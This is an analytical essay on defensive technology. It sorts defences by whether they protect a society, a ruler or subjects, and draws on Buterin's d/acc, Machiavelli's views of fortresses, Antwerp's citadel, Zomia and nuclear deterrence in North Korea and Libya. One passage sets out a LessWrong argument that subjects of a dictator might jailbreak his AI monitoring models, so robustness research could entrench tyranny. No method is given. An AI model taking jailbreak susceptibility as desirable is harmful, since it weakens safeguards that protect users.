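# Defensive technology for rulers and for their subjects

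## Three kinds of defence and how to tell them apart

Defensive technology is any tool, structure or technique that makes an attack harder to carry out or less damaging. Examples include city walls, vaccines, door locks and encrypted messages. Military planners and security researchers mostly study such technology as a contest between a community and an outside attacker. But governments and their subjects also attack each other, subjects by coup, revolt and assassination, and governments by search, arrest and confiscation. A device that protects a country from its enemies may also change who holds power within it.

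Defences can be divided into three classes, according to who needs protection from whom. A *society's shield* protects a whole population from outside attack or harm. For example, a public air-raid shelter protects anybody in the street from foreign bombers. A *ruler's shield* protects a government or leader from the people it governs, or from its own officials. A president's armoured car does both, since it stops a bullet from a citizen in the crowd as well as one from a rebellious officer. A *subject's shield* protects individuals or groups from their own government. A curtained voting booth does this by preventing officials from seeing how people voted and punishing them for it.

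The names don't imply approval or disapproval. An elected government facing a military coup needs a ruler's shield, and most of its citizens will be glad it has one. The three classes also leave out ordinary crime, where one private citizen harms another, although devices that people buy against burglars often matter when the police come to the door.

### The offence-defence balance and the party it leaves out

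Researchers compare attack and defence using the offence-defence balance, which is roughly how cheap and easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders", and adds that harms become less likely and less severe as the balance shifts toward defence. An older and stricter definition comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher number is better for the defender.

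*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several competing meanings of the term. Some writers infer the balance from spending, and conclude that offence has the advantage if defenders have to outspend attackers. Others look at the extent of the damage, at how difficult and inconvenient each side's work is, or at vulnerability, since a small and less advanced state may be able to threaten the many digital targets of a rich one. These measures can conflict, because an attack may be cheap to launch and still do little harm. The ratio has one practical merit, since nobody can work it out without first saying who is attacking whom.

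The balance between attack and defence can differ depending on whether the attacker is a foreign state or the ruler's own subjects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a governor holds a province with a garrison of local conscripts that costs 100 a year. A neighbouring state would have to spend 300 to defeat it, so the balance against invasion is 3. The people of the province could defeat it for 50, because they live next to the soldiers and are related to some of them, so the balance against revolt is 0.5. The governor then replaces the conscripts with foreign mercenaries with armoured vehicles, also for 100 a year. The balance against invasion rises only to 3.1. But the mercenaries have no relatives among the people, and a revolt would now cost 400, so the balance against revolt rises to 4. An analyst who compared only the two states would miss this second change.

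Another ratio treats the governor as the attacker. It compares what he must spend to seize a household's grain or read its letters with what the household spends to prevent him. This ratio can change independently of the others. A bulletproof car, for example, makes the governor harder to kill without helping him read anyone's letters. A good cipher protects a household's letters and leaves the car as effective as before, although people plotting against the governor can also use the cipher.

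Advice to favour defence is sensible between two hostile states, or between a society and a terrorist group, but it gives no direction between a ruler and his subjects until somebody decides which of them counts as the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* holds that the goal is to push the balance further toward defence, whichever side has the advantage now. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle very powerful AI, deals with dual-use technology, which has both protective and harmful uses. It would spread the kind in which defence dominates as widely as possible and hold back the kind that could give attackers catastrophic power.

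### Why defence might favour free government

The best-known programme for building defensive technology takes rulers into account. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, set it out in an essay in late 2023 and called it d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands variously for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. In passages quoted in Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues that a world which favours defence is safer and also makes it easier for open and freedom-respecting forms of government to thrive.

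Buterin's rough argument is that where defence is easy, a small community can refuse a large one's demands and run its own affairs without handing power to a protector. If defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all and then rule by the strongest, as he put it when he returned to the subject in *d/acc* (2025). Rule by the strongest can also come about, he says, when somebody offers protection in a dangerous environment and then stays in power permanently. He likes to illustrate the argument with geography. In a podcast interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he wanted technology to make the world "more like mountains and rivers" and less like the steppes of Mongolia, where people conquer or are conquered.

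The 2025 essay narrows the claim in its opening paragraph. Buterin wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived beyond the reach of lowland states, and "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles are highly defensive, so if they helped lords to dominate the people around them, favouring defence cannot be enough to produce free government, and something else about Switzerland and Zomia must also contribute. Ownership may be one such factor. A mountain range shelters everybody in the valley and nobody can close it to some of them, whereas whoever holds a castle's gate decides who comes in.

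Buterin's categories don't capture this difference. He told 80,000 Hours that he sorts technologies by medium and size: large physical things, small physical things (mostly biology), defences against hacking, and defences against scams and misinformation. Under large physical things, he discusses both Ukraine's success against the Russian fleet, which depends on a state at war, and independent solar power for homes and villages, which depends on whoever owns the roof. He is wary of the military technologies in this category because a weapon made for one war soon turns up in another.

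### The status-quo objection

*Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues against the assumption that defence is good in itself. It divides defensive technologies by what they do for the status quo. Some, such as encryption and fuse boxes, secure it. Others, such as pandemic forecasting, warn of threats to it. A third kind, such as sprinklers and airbags, helps to restore it or limit the damage after something has gone wrong. All three preserve or restore the status quo, so the worth of a defence depends on what it preserves. People who are unhappy with current conditions have good reason to hope that nobody makes them harder to change.

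The post's main example is robustness research, a branch of AI safety that looks entirely protective. It tries to make AI models resistant to jailbreaking, which means phrasing requests in ways that lead a model to drop its restrictions. Researchers do this work to keep criminals from misusing powerful systems. But a dictator could have monitoring models pre-installed in the nation's hardware to watch how people use the internet, and use AI agents to remove unwelcome opinions from online platforms. If these models were easy to jailbreak, his subjects might be able to divert them and build digital spaces in which to plan an uprising. Better robustness research would make this less likely.

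The post concedes that the case may look a little contrived, and it offers no real instance of it. The argument doesn't need one, because a published technique works for whoever applies it, whatever its inventors intended. The post also gives several shorter examples. Tools that forecast threats can forecast insurrection, and misinformation filters can make a culture more uniform. Its author still thinks that most defensive technologies do more good than harm, because people agree about so much. Hardly anyone wants house fires or plagues, for example. The problem arises mostly with defences that protect human arrangements against people who want to end them.

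But "status quo" is too broad a term for this, because a private conversation between two friends is also a status quo, and encryption preserves it against the censor. The stronger objection from the dictator example is that the subjects are the ones who need to attack, since jailbreaking and revolt are both offence by any ordinary definition. If every defence were strong, people with a decent government would be safer, but people with a bad one would lose one of their few ways out of it. Buterin's original claim that favouring defence favours freedom does not, as it stands, deal with this problem.

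Nielsen (2024) writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that "one person's offensive technology is another person's defensive technology." Bostrom (2002) listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while many people see it as a tool of tyranny. A vaccine looks purely protective until one group denies it to another. Nielsen found that well-informed people often said the right classification of a technology was obvious, but disagreed about what it was. In his 2023 notes, he had already suggested that asking "whose interest is this in?" is often clearer than asking whether something is offensive or defensive, though he thought the question of interests was tricky too.

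### The answer from decentralisation

Buterin's 2025 essay argues that defence must also be decentralised, which offers an answer to the LessWrong post even though the essay does not address it. He objects to pursuing defensive technology without minding who controls it, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". His main evidence is the record of governments and international bodies during Covid. The extreme outcome he describes, which other writers have discussed as a hypothetical, is that everybody wears a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. He would rather build tools that keep people safe whether or not good people are in charge. The dictator's monitoring models fail that test because one office runs all of them.

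How much weight this deserves depends partly on how much one trusts governments. People disagree about that, and better engineering will not settle it. Buterin suggested to 80,000 Hours that anyone who would accept their own government having overwhelming power should imagine that power going to a major government picked at random. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, attributed his fairly trusting attitude to growing up in Australia, whose government he thought among the more benevolent, and Buterin replied that he came from Russia.

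The reply leaves much unresolved, even for someone who shares Buterin's distrust. It is advice to builders about what to build, and it doesn't bind people who copy the result. A dictator can take an openly published robustness technique and install it centrally. The LessWrong post makes this point about open science in general. It suggests safeguards, such as releasing a defence if it would protect many people while those who steal it could harm few, or if its makers are very good at judging who will use it. These safeguards depend on someone's judgement, not on any property of the technology.

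Decentralisation may not reach ordinary people. Medieval lords with castles were decentralised from a king's point of view. A tool can likewise take power from the central government and give it to a provincial boss, a landlord or a company, leaving the people under them no better off. Nielsen doubts that even open-source software, which anyone may inspect and change, avoids this problem. His browser is open source, so in principle he can rewrite it. In practice, few people have the skill to modify such software and fewer still have the resources, so he and nearly everyone else are stuck with what they get, and the toolmakers keep control.

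Buterin himself would want a central switch if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak a check on AI. The switch would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way would be to fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it running unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign a permission every week. The signatures would cover every machine or none, so nobody could use them to shut down one country's machines while another's kept running. That limits what the holders of the switch can do with it, but any one of the three bodies could still halt every machine by declining to sign.

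### Four questions to ask of a device

The word "decentralised" therefore needs breaking up, and so does "defensive". Four questions do most of the sorting.

1. Whose attack does it stop? The answer might be a foreign army, a virus, a rebellious colonel, a crowd or a tax inspector, and often it is several of these.
2. Who is the point of control, meaning the person or body able to switch the defence off, withhold it or turn it to another use?
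3. What does the smallest working unit cost, and who can run it?
4. Does it work by blocking harm or by watching people?

In simple cases, the kind of defence depends on who the attacker is. Who controls the defence indicates how long it is likely to remain that kind. A voting booth is a defence for subjects because it stops officials from learning how people vote, but the government puts the booth up and can take the curtain down. The protection lasts only as long as courts, observers or habit keep the government from doing so.

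Cost matters because a defence that works only on a large scale tends to belong to those who can afford it. George Orwell argued something similar about weapons in 1945. The relevant cost is that of the smallest unit that does the job, including the people needed to operate it. A barrier mostly just blocks whoever runs into it and keeps no record. A device that watches has to collect information about everybody in view to find the few who mean harm, and its owner can use that information for purposes outside the original plan.

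The lock on the front door of a flat stops burglars, and it also stops an official who wants to look round while the tenant is out. The tenant holds the key, one lock works by itself, most households can afford it, and it blocks entry without recording anything. All four features make it lean toward being a subject's shield, though a weak one, since police with a ram can break through in a minute. Nielsen remarks, in an argument about banning dangerous technologies, that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. The same holds against the state, and there the benefit adds up across a city, because a government that wants to search ten thousand flats in secret has to get through ten thousand locked doors.

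A police camera on a street may help to catch the same burglar, but the police control it. The smallest unit that works is too large for any household to run, because the camera needs cables, storage, somebody to go through the pictures and officers to act on them. It also works by watching people. The government can therefore turn the camera into a ruler's shield whenever it likes, without asking anybody or buying much. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that in Russia the authorities let a protest take place, use cameras and facial recognition to work out who was there, and knock on their doors days or months later.

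Either device can move from one class to another with a small change in where it is placed or who controls it. If the housing ministry has a master key to every flat, the lock still keeps out burglars but no longer protects anyone from the ministry. If the bolt is on the outside of the door, it can be used to imprison the occupant. A police camera is part of a society's shield when it is pointed at a harbour mouth to spot saboteurs landing from abroad, but a ruler's shield when it is placed over the entrance to an opposition party's office. The same camera can even be a subject's shield. In the corridor of a police station, it protects prisoners from the police if an independent court holds the recordings.

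The class describes a deployment, which includes the device, its location, its operator and the rules that bind the operator. Neither the device's parts nor the purpose stated on the purchase order is enough to identify the class. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that smart-city projects, transport networks and payment systems in China all produce data that feed the surveillance apparatus. It finds the line between public service and population monitoring "vanishingly thin". Passengers on those transport networks also appear in a monitoring system as they travel.

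Control of a deployed technology can also change. An elected council may install cameras under strict rules about who sees the pictures, but after a coup, whoever takes power controls the cameras and sets the rules. Nielsen concludes that any judgement about whether a line of work reduces risk needs regular revision by independent people from different backgrounds. A change of government is an obvious time for such a revision.

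## Castles, citadels and city walls

People could change the use of a stone wall as easily as they can change a camera's. Whether the wall protected rulers or their subjects depended on where it stood and who controlled the gate.

A town wall surrounded the homes of the people it protected. The town council typically kept the keys, and citizens took turns on watch. They could shut out a foreign army or their own prince's soldiers, so the wall protected them against their ruler as well as against invaders. Conquerors knew this, and Machiavelli notes in *Discourses on the First Ten Books of Titus Livius* that the Romans razed the walls of towns they had taken by force and wanted to hold.

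A lord's castle stood among the villages that supplied its food. In a raid, the villagers might find shelter inside if the lord let them in. The same walls protected him as a ruler if the villagers rose against him, and as a subject if he quarrelled with the king.

A citadel was a fortress that a ruler built in a city, or on its edge, to control it. It usually had one gate toward the streets and another toward open country, so that soldiers could come and go without the city's permission.

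### Aristotle and Machiavelli on fortresses

The distinction goes back at least to the fourth century BC, when Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that an acropolis, a fortified height inside a city, suits a monarchy or an oligarchy, level ground suits a democracy, and several strong places suit an aristocracy. He doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that whoever controls the only height can resist everyone below. On a plain nobody has that advantage, and with several strongholds no single noble family can dominate the others.

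Aristotle treats the outer wall differently, as something every city needs whatever its constitution. He argues that besiegers may be too numerous for courage to stop, and that their missiles and siege engines had improved a great deal. He thought it out of date to say that a brave people should do without walls, as some of his contemporaries did. He also points out that only a walled city can choose whether to fight in the open. Within the walls, he wanted some districts to keep the old irregular street plan, because it made it hard for attackers to find their way in and for strangers to get out. Such streets would help residents against a tyrant's guards as much as against foreigners.

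In the *Discourses*, Machiavelli writes that rulers build fortresses against either enemies or subjects, and that "in the first case they are not necessary, in the second harmful." *The Prince* is less hostile to fortresses, and advises a prince to build them only if he has more to fear from his people than from foreigners. But it adds that the best fortress is not to be hated by the people, because once they have taken up arms they will always find foreigners willing to help.

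*The Prince* allows one recent exception, Caterina Sforza, Countess of Forlì. After her husband was killed, she held out in her fortress against a popular attack, waited for help from Milan and recovered her state. She succeeded because no foreign power was then in a position to help the people. When Cesare Borgia attacked her some years later, the people took his side and the fortress was of little use to her. By Machiavelli's account, then, a fortress protects a ruler from a revolt only if an army is on its way to relieve him and the rebels have no ally.

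The *Discourses* add that a prince who thinks he can hold his people by force treats them worse, which produces the revolt he feared. Machiavelli's example is Milan, where Francesco Sforza built a castle after becoming duke. His heirs felt safe in it and committed all kinds of violence, and they lost the state as soon as the French attacked. Machiavelli thinks that without the castle they would have noticed the danger sooner, changed their conduct and faced the French with the people's support.

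Machiavelli's favourite case is Genoa. Louis XII of France recovered the city after a revolt in 1507 and built a fortress on a headland, from which his guns commanded the port and much of the town. Machiavelli thought it the strongest yet known. In 1512 the French were driven out of Italy, and Genoa rebelled again despite the fortress. Ottaviano Fregoso took power, spent sixteen months starving out the fortress, and then demolished it, although many people advised him to keep it as a refuge. A thousand infantry had usually been enough to overturn the government of Genoa, but Fregoso's enemies attacked with ten thousand after the demolition and failed.

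Machiavelli's evidence that castles make rulers hated is weaker than it looks. A ruler whom people already hate has more reason to build a castle, so the fall of the Sforzas can't show that the castle caused the hatred. A list of revolts also leaves out the ones that never started because a garrison was watching. Machiavelli explains away the cases that go against him, too. When Brescia rebelled, the French still held its fortress, and their commander Gaston de Foix marched from Bologna and retook the town through it. Machiavelli replies that a ruler rarely has such an army three days away. When the Romans used Tarentum's fortress to recover the town, he says that their general would have managed it some other way, which may be true but could be said of any fortress that worked.

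His point about relief is stronger, and Brescia supports it. A fortress inside a hostile town lets its garrison hold out longer, which helps only if a relief force is coming.

### The citadel at Antwerp

Antwerp, the richest city in the Low Countries, acquired a modern town wall and a citadel within thirty years. The wall was built first, in the 1540s and early 1550s. The City of Antwerp's brochure on these ramparts, *Spaanse omwalling*, also describes the later citadel, known as the *dwangburcht*, or coercion castle, whose soldiers helped keep the city under control.

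Philip II of Spain also ruled the Low Countries. In 1566 Protestant crowds smashed images in churches across the region, and the following year he sent the Duke of Alba to restore order. Work on a citadel in Antwerp began that October, although preparations for castles there and in several other towns went back to 1564, before the riots. The Italian engineer Paciotto designed the citadel as a regular pentagon with a bastion, or projecting gun platform, at each corner. Two sides faced open country, one faced the river Scheldt, and one faced the city's fortifications. The fifth faced the city itself, and only an enemy already inside Antwerp could attack it.

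The Duke of Alba's 16th-century citadel in Antwerp had room for about 2,000 Spanish soldiers, according to TripByTrip's *Antwerp archaeologists uncover remains of 16th century citadel of Alba* (2026). It was meant both to repel attackers and to maintain control over the city, according to *Archaeological research Duke of Alva's fortress* by KMSKA, the Royal Museum of Fine Arts, which stands on part of the site. The Brussels Times' *Antwerp reckons again with its hated Spanish fortress* puts more emphasis on control of the city, and reports that the citadel's guns pointed at Antwerp's rooftops as much as at any foreign threat.

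The citadel's major test came in 1576. Fagel (2020) reconstructs the events from pamphlets, letters and engravings in *The Origins of the Spanish Fury at Antwerp (1576)*. The king's governor-general died in March, leaving nobody clearly in charge. In July Spanish soldiers who had gone unpaid for years mutinied and occupied the town of Aalst. By late September the States-General, the assembly of the provinces, was raising an army, and the authorities in Brussels had outlawed all Spanish troops in the country.

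Power in Antwerp was shared between Champagney, the civil governor, and Sancho Dávila, who commanded the citadel. Champagney supported the king's government but fiercely opposed the Spanish military presence. Under a signed agreement, the city would keep out the soldiers of the States-General and Dávila would keep the mutineers out of the citadel. The agreement did not last. Dávila gathered loyal troops through the citadel's outside gate, where the city could not stop them. Champagney let a States-General army into the town, and the defenders began digging trenches and placing guns opposite the citadel. On the morning of 4 November the mutineers from Aalst arrived, and Dávila let them into the citadel.

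The garrison attacked the city that day. Fagel cites the military historian Etienne Rooms, who counts about 4,000 infantry and 800 cavalry on the royal side and 9,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry in the city. The city also had a large civic guard, but its men had orders to wait at home for a summons that never came. Many of the soldiers assigned to the trenches had gone to the inns. The rest resisted for hours before the Spanish broke through. The victors then plundered Antwerp and burned its new town hall. The States-General claimed 18,000 deaths, but historians now tend to put the number of civilians killed at about 2,500.

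Fagel argues that this "Spanish Fury" was an organised battle followed by a sack, though many accounts describe it as a mutiny that got out of hand, as The Brussels Times still does. The mutineers fought under their own banners and elected leader, but in the same squadrons as the other Spanish troops and under Dávila's overall command. If Fagel is right, the citadel did roughly what Alba had wanted, giving a smaller force a secure place to assemble within reach of the streets and a way to bring in reinforcements. It is harder to say how much of the victory was due to the fort and how much to the empty trenches.

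The victory did the king little good, because he did not want his richest city in the Low Countries destroyed. His new governor-general, Don Juan of Austria, wrote to Dávila that the events had given him great pain. Dávila answered that States-General troops had already attacked the citadels of Ghent and Valenciennes, and that Antwerp's would have been next. He may have been right about the danger, but the king had paid for the citadel to control Antwerp, and it was Dávila who decided when to use it.

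### Taking down one side

The citadel changed hands nine months later without a long siege. *De Gulden Passer. Jaargang 61-63*, a Flemish journal of book history, describes a military conspiracy that expelled the garrison on 1 and 2 August 1577, when the garrison was suspected of being in league with Don Juan. Antwerp's civic militia then moved in. The expulsion fits Machiavelli's warning that rulers lose fortresses through the treachery of the men who guard them.

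The city government, with the consent of the States-General, decided to pull down the side that faced the town. It kept the remaining sides as the southern end of the town wall. Utrecht and Ghent did nearly the same that year with citadels that Philip's father, Charles V, had ordered.

By removing a fifth of the fortress, the townspeople had turned a defence for their ruler into part of the town's own defences. Soldiers in the remaining bastions could still fire on an army approaching from the country, but they no longer had a wall between themselves and the citizens behind them. Any future commander would therefore depend on the town's goodwill, whatever he had promised and whoever paid him. The townspeople had also gained some protection from their ruler, because his troops no longer had a safe base at the edge of the streets.

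It is less clear how far ordinary people shared in the decision to demolish the citadel. KMSKA's *The Fall of Alba's Citadel. Image and Memory in Turbulent Times*, written for an exhibition in 2026, reports that documents from the time show the city authorities and the city guard keeping tight control of the work, forcing people to take part and fining those who stayed away. Later generations remembered the demolition as a joyful liberation. Control of the fort had passed from the king's officer to the city government, but labourers had little more say over the city government than they had over the officer.

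The conversion lasted about eight years. Spain retook Antwerp in 1585 and rebuilt the citadel. In 1605 the city withstood an attack by Maurice of Nassau. Royal Collection Trust's *View of Antwerp, 1605* records the attack, with the citadel in the foreground. Maurice commanded the army of the rebel Dutch provinces, so he might have seemed an invader to a Catholic merchant inside the walls and a liberator to a Protestant exile from Antwerp.

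The fort was last used against the city during the Belgian Revolution of 1830, when Dutch troops who still held it bombarded the district of Sint-Andries. They surrendered in 1832, after a French siege. According to The Brussels Times, the new Belgian state was determined that nobody should use Antwerp's defences against Antwerp again, so it built rings of forts further out with their guns facing away from the city. The citadel was demolished in the 1870s.

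### What artillery changed

Between the age of the castle and that of Alba's citadel, heavy guns changed which walls were worth having. Medieval builders made walls tall to stop men with ladders, but tall, fairly thin walls were easy targets for cannon. Small castles suffered most. Machiavelli says in the *Discourses* that artillery made small places impossible to defend, because the garrison had no room to fall back behind earthworks once the guns broke the wall.

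High ground lost some of its value too. In *The Seven Books on the Art of War*, Machiavelli calls strongholds on easily climbed mountains very weak in his day, because attackers could use guns and tunnel under the walls. Builders often chose a plain instead and relied on design for strength. Machiavelli recommends a twisting wall with many recesses, so that defenders can hit an attacker from the side as well as from the front. Italian engineers developed this idea into the bastioned fort. Its walls were low, thick and backed with earth, and its arrow-shaped bastions stuck out far enough for the guns on each to sweep the ground in front of the next.

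Attackers had therefore gained an advantage from cannon and then lost much of it. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, the summary and excerpts of his interview with 80,000 Hours, describes something similar in ancient China. The Mohists, a philosophical school, helped cities improve their walls, which reduced the toll of invasion until siege technology caught up.

Strong defences returned to Europe, but not for everyone who had once had them, because the smallest fort worth building had become much bigger. A minor lord could afford a tower and a few men to hold it, but a bastioned front took up a lot of land, needed guns along its whole length and was of little use without a large garrison. Alba's citadel in Antwerp covered the whole of what is now the city's southern district.

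Even a prosperous city could ruin itself by building fortifications. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) gives the example of the republic of Siena, which began an ambitious programme of fortification in 1553. When its enemies attacked the next year, the works were unfinished and the republic had no money left for a relief force. It surrendered in 1555. Decades earlier, Machiavelli had thought that a state with a good army could defend itself without fortresses, but that fortresses could not defend a state without a good army.

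Kings and other great princes gained most, since they could tax whole provinces to pay for forts and for the guns to breach other people's forts. Lesser nobles could no longer defy them from behind private walls. Peasants on a noble's land benefited only partly at most, because their local lord's power passed to a more distant ruler and they could not afford fortifications of their own.

Rich cities also gained, as long as they controlled their own gates. A city with modern ramparts and a loyal militia could shut out its prince as well as his enemies, which gave the prince good reason to want a citadel attached to the ramparts. Antwerp's expensive town wall made the city harder to enter, but within a generation the same engineering was used to build a citadel whose outside gate ensured that the king's soldiers could always bypass the wall.

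### Zomia and Switzerland

Buterin's historical case for d/acc relies more on terrain than on walls. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he credits the mountains with protecting Switzerland's unusually liberal government, including while Nazi-held territory surrounded it. He also cites the historian Sarah Paine's theory that island powers that depend on the sea tend to value freedom, trade and openness, and gives the British Empire as an example. The sea protected Britain from invasion, but the navy that guarded the Channel also helped Britain rule people overseas who had never chosen its government.

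The political scientist James C. Scott wrote a history of the hill peoples of Zomia, a region of upland Southeast Asia, in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). The rice-growing kingdoms of the lowlands needed people close to the capital to pay taxes in grain, do forced labour and serve as soldiers. Scott argues that for centuries many of those who wanted to avoid this moved into the hills, where steep, roadless country slowed any army that came after them. They also lived in ways that made them hard to govern. They moved their fields, planted root crops that a tax collector could not easily find or carry away, and split into small groups when threatened.

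In Scott's account, the hills served almost purely to protect subjects from rulers, and a family needed no wealth to use them. But not everyone who lived there was free. Some hill peoples kept slaves and raided others for captives, as Scott acknowledges.

Scott thinks that the mountain refuge largely closed after the Second World War, and warns readers not to apply his argument to later decades. The mountains had protected people because they were hard to cross. Railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters let governments reach places that had once taken a soldier weeks to reach on foot.

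Scott's account of the earlier period is also disputed. The historian Victor Lieberman argued in 2010 that Scott gives too much weight to flight from lowland states and too little to the ecology of the hills in explaining how people farmed and organised themselves there. If Lieberman is right, the terrain still hampered the lowland kingdoms, but shifting cultivation and small villages are poor evidence that people were trying to escape.

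Switzerland's mountain communities governed themselves to a degree that was rare in Europe, but Swiss cantons also ruled subject territories. In Uri, one of the founding cantons, the male citizens met in the open air to choose officials and vote on laws. Yet Uri ruled the Leventina, an equally mountainous Alpine valley on the other side of the Gotthard pass. When the valley's inhabitants rebelled in 1755, Uri suppressed the revolt and executed its leaders. From 1536, Bern governed the French-speaking region of Vaud through bailiffs, some of whom lived in castles that Bern had taken from the dukes of Savoy. Several cantons ruled Thurgau jointly.

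Good defences against outsiders helped the citizens of Uri and Bern to run their own affairs, as Buterin says. They also made it harder for outsiders to help the people whom those citizens ruled, and Machiavelli thought a fortress worked only if a ruler's subjects lacked such help. That condition stopped holding in January 1798, when Vaud broke away from Bern with French backing and a French army marched in. The old confederation collapsed within months, and the republic that France put in its place abolished the status of subject territory.

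## Nuclear weapons and air defences

A defence strong enough to stop the French army of 1798 would have protected the citizens of Bern from invasion and also preserved their rule over their subjects. Nuclear weapons are the strongest such defence so far, because few governments would invade a country that could destroy their cities in return.

Whether such a weapon also protects a ruler from his own people depends on how likely foreigners would otherwise be to help them revolt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dictator faces a 10 per cent chance of a serious revolt each year, and that a revolt succeeds 10 per cent of the time without foreign help and 60 per cent of the time with it. If foreigners would help in a third of revolts, his yearly risk of being overthrown by one is about 2.7 per cent, and a weapon that keeps all foreigners out cuts it to 1 per cent. If they would help in only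 one revolt in fifty, the weapon cuts his risk only from 1.1 per cent to 1 per cent.

Foreign powers have seldom removed governments. The political scientist Alexander Downes counts 120 leaders who lost power this way between 1816 and 2011, according to the encyclopedia entry *Regime change*. The foreign powers did not always intervene to help the people. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's constitutional prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, which left the Shah with far more power. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) pointed to Iraq after 2003 as evidence that removing a hostile government is much easier than shaping what replaces it. Still, some rulers may behave better because they fear intervention, and a count of removals doesn't measure that.

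### Orwell on expensive weapons

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell asked in *You and the Atom Bomb* how difficult the new weapon was to make. If any laboratory could have produced it, he thought, the difference between great and small states would have vanished and the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. But President Truman's remarks suggested that a bomb required an enormous industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage.

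He then argued that, with exceptions, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited muskets, which could be made almost anywhere, with the success of the American and French revolutions. Later rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for independence. After that, he argued, every advance in weapons had favoured the state over the individual.

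Orwell expected two or three super-states to acquire the bomb and tacitly agree never to use it on each other. They would use it, or threaten to, only against people who could not retaliate. Since none could conquer the others, they would probably go on ruling the world between them, and their subjects might lose all power to revolt. He feared the result would be a period as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

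This argument combines the claim that costly weapons favour rulers over subjects with the claim that a state nobody can conquer can keep its rulers in place indefinitely. These need separate tests because one could be true without the other. A deterrent that every small dictatorship could afford would make many states unconquerable, while remaining far too expensive for any of their subjects.

The bomb has turned out to be roughly that sort of weapon. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, built it while many of its people went hungry. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) cites an estimate that the country was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2 per cent of its national income. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no rebel group or private citizen has built one.

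The political results don't fit the rule about cost very well. The United States, Britain and France built nuclear weapons, the most expensive in history, and kept their elected governments. Dozens of other countries became democracies in the half-century after 1945. The longbow, a cheap weapon, doesn't fit well either, since England's archers served a king and the peasants who rebelled in 1381 lost.

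One reason is that a nuclear weapon is nearly useless against a crowd. A ruler who used one on a rebellious district of his capital would destroy the city he governed from. The dominant weapons between rulers and their subjects are still the rifles, armoured vehicles and aircraft of the army and police. Orwell's rule may hold better for these weapons.

### North Korea and Libya

No foreign power has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed country, so the first half of the claim about unconquerable states has held up so far. Writers who think the bomb keeps dictators in power usually compare North Korea with Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in December 2003, and Western governments eased their sanctions. When Libyans rose against him in 2011, the United States and its NATO allies helped the rebels with air strikes, as the Cato Institute's *How Washington Encourages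 Nuclear Proliferation* recounts. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and the Kim family still rules.

Rapp-Hooper and Waltz concluded in *Libya's lesson for North Korea* that a dictator who wants to keep power should keep his nuclear weapons. According to Stallard's *The Iran war will provoke a new nuclear age* (2026), Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, drew a similar lesson in 2017. Kim Jong Un told his parliament in March 2026 that a "nuclear shield" now protected North Korea. Stallard cites estimates that he has 40 to 50 warheads.

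But Gaddafi had no nuclear weapons to keep. His programme consisted largely of imported centrifuge parts, many still in their crates, and was years from producing a bomb. If he had continued, he might still have had no bomb when the revolt began in 2011, or he might have been attacked earlier, as Syria was when Israel struck its reactor in 2007. His troops had reached the edge of Benghazi, the rebels' main city, when the air strikes began. If he had been able to threaten Rome with a nuclear missile, however, NATO might well have stayed away and he might have crushed the revolt.

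The North Korean half of the comparison is also difficult, because the regime had survived for nearly sixty years before its first nuclear test. Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, describe how it came close to being attacked in June 1994. When President Kim Young-sam of South Korea learned of an American plan to bomb the nuclear site at Yongbyon, he summoned the US ambassador and pleaded with President Clinton to call it off, saying that a war would kill countless people and wreck the economy. In their view, the North was able to finish its bomb because South Korea refused to accept the harm a war would bring, whereas Israel accepted it against Iraq, Syria and Iran. Fourteen years later, Kim Young-sam privately told an American diplomat that he regretted having opposed the strike.

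According to an analysis by the research group 38 North, summarised in Digi24's *Coreea de Nord urmărește și ia notițe*, North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses in such a war because it had conventional artillery within range of Seoul and probably many chemical weapons. The later nuclear arsenal therefore added to a deterrent that had already worked. It may still have added a lot, since a long-range missile threatens American cities, which artillery near the border cannot reach.

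A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons and calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the system through which he commands them, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The parliament added the plan to the constitution in March 2026, as Kuhn (2026) reports in *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's*. The threat is meant to stop foreigners from killing Kim. If they killed him anyway and his officers obeyed the law, some 26 million North Koreans would face retaliation for the strike, so on this point the interests of ruler and population are opposed.

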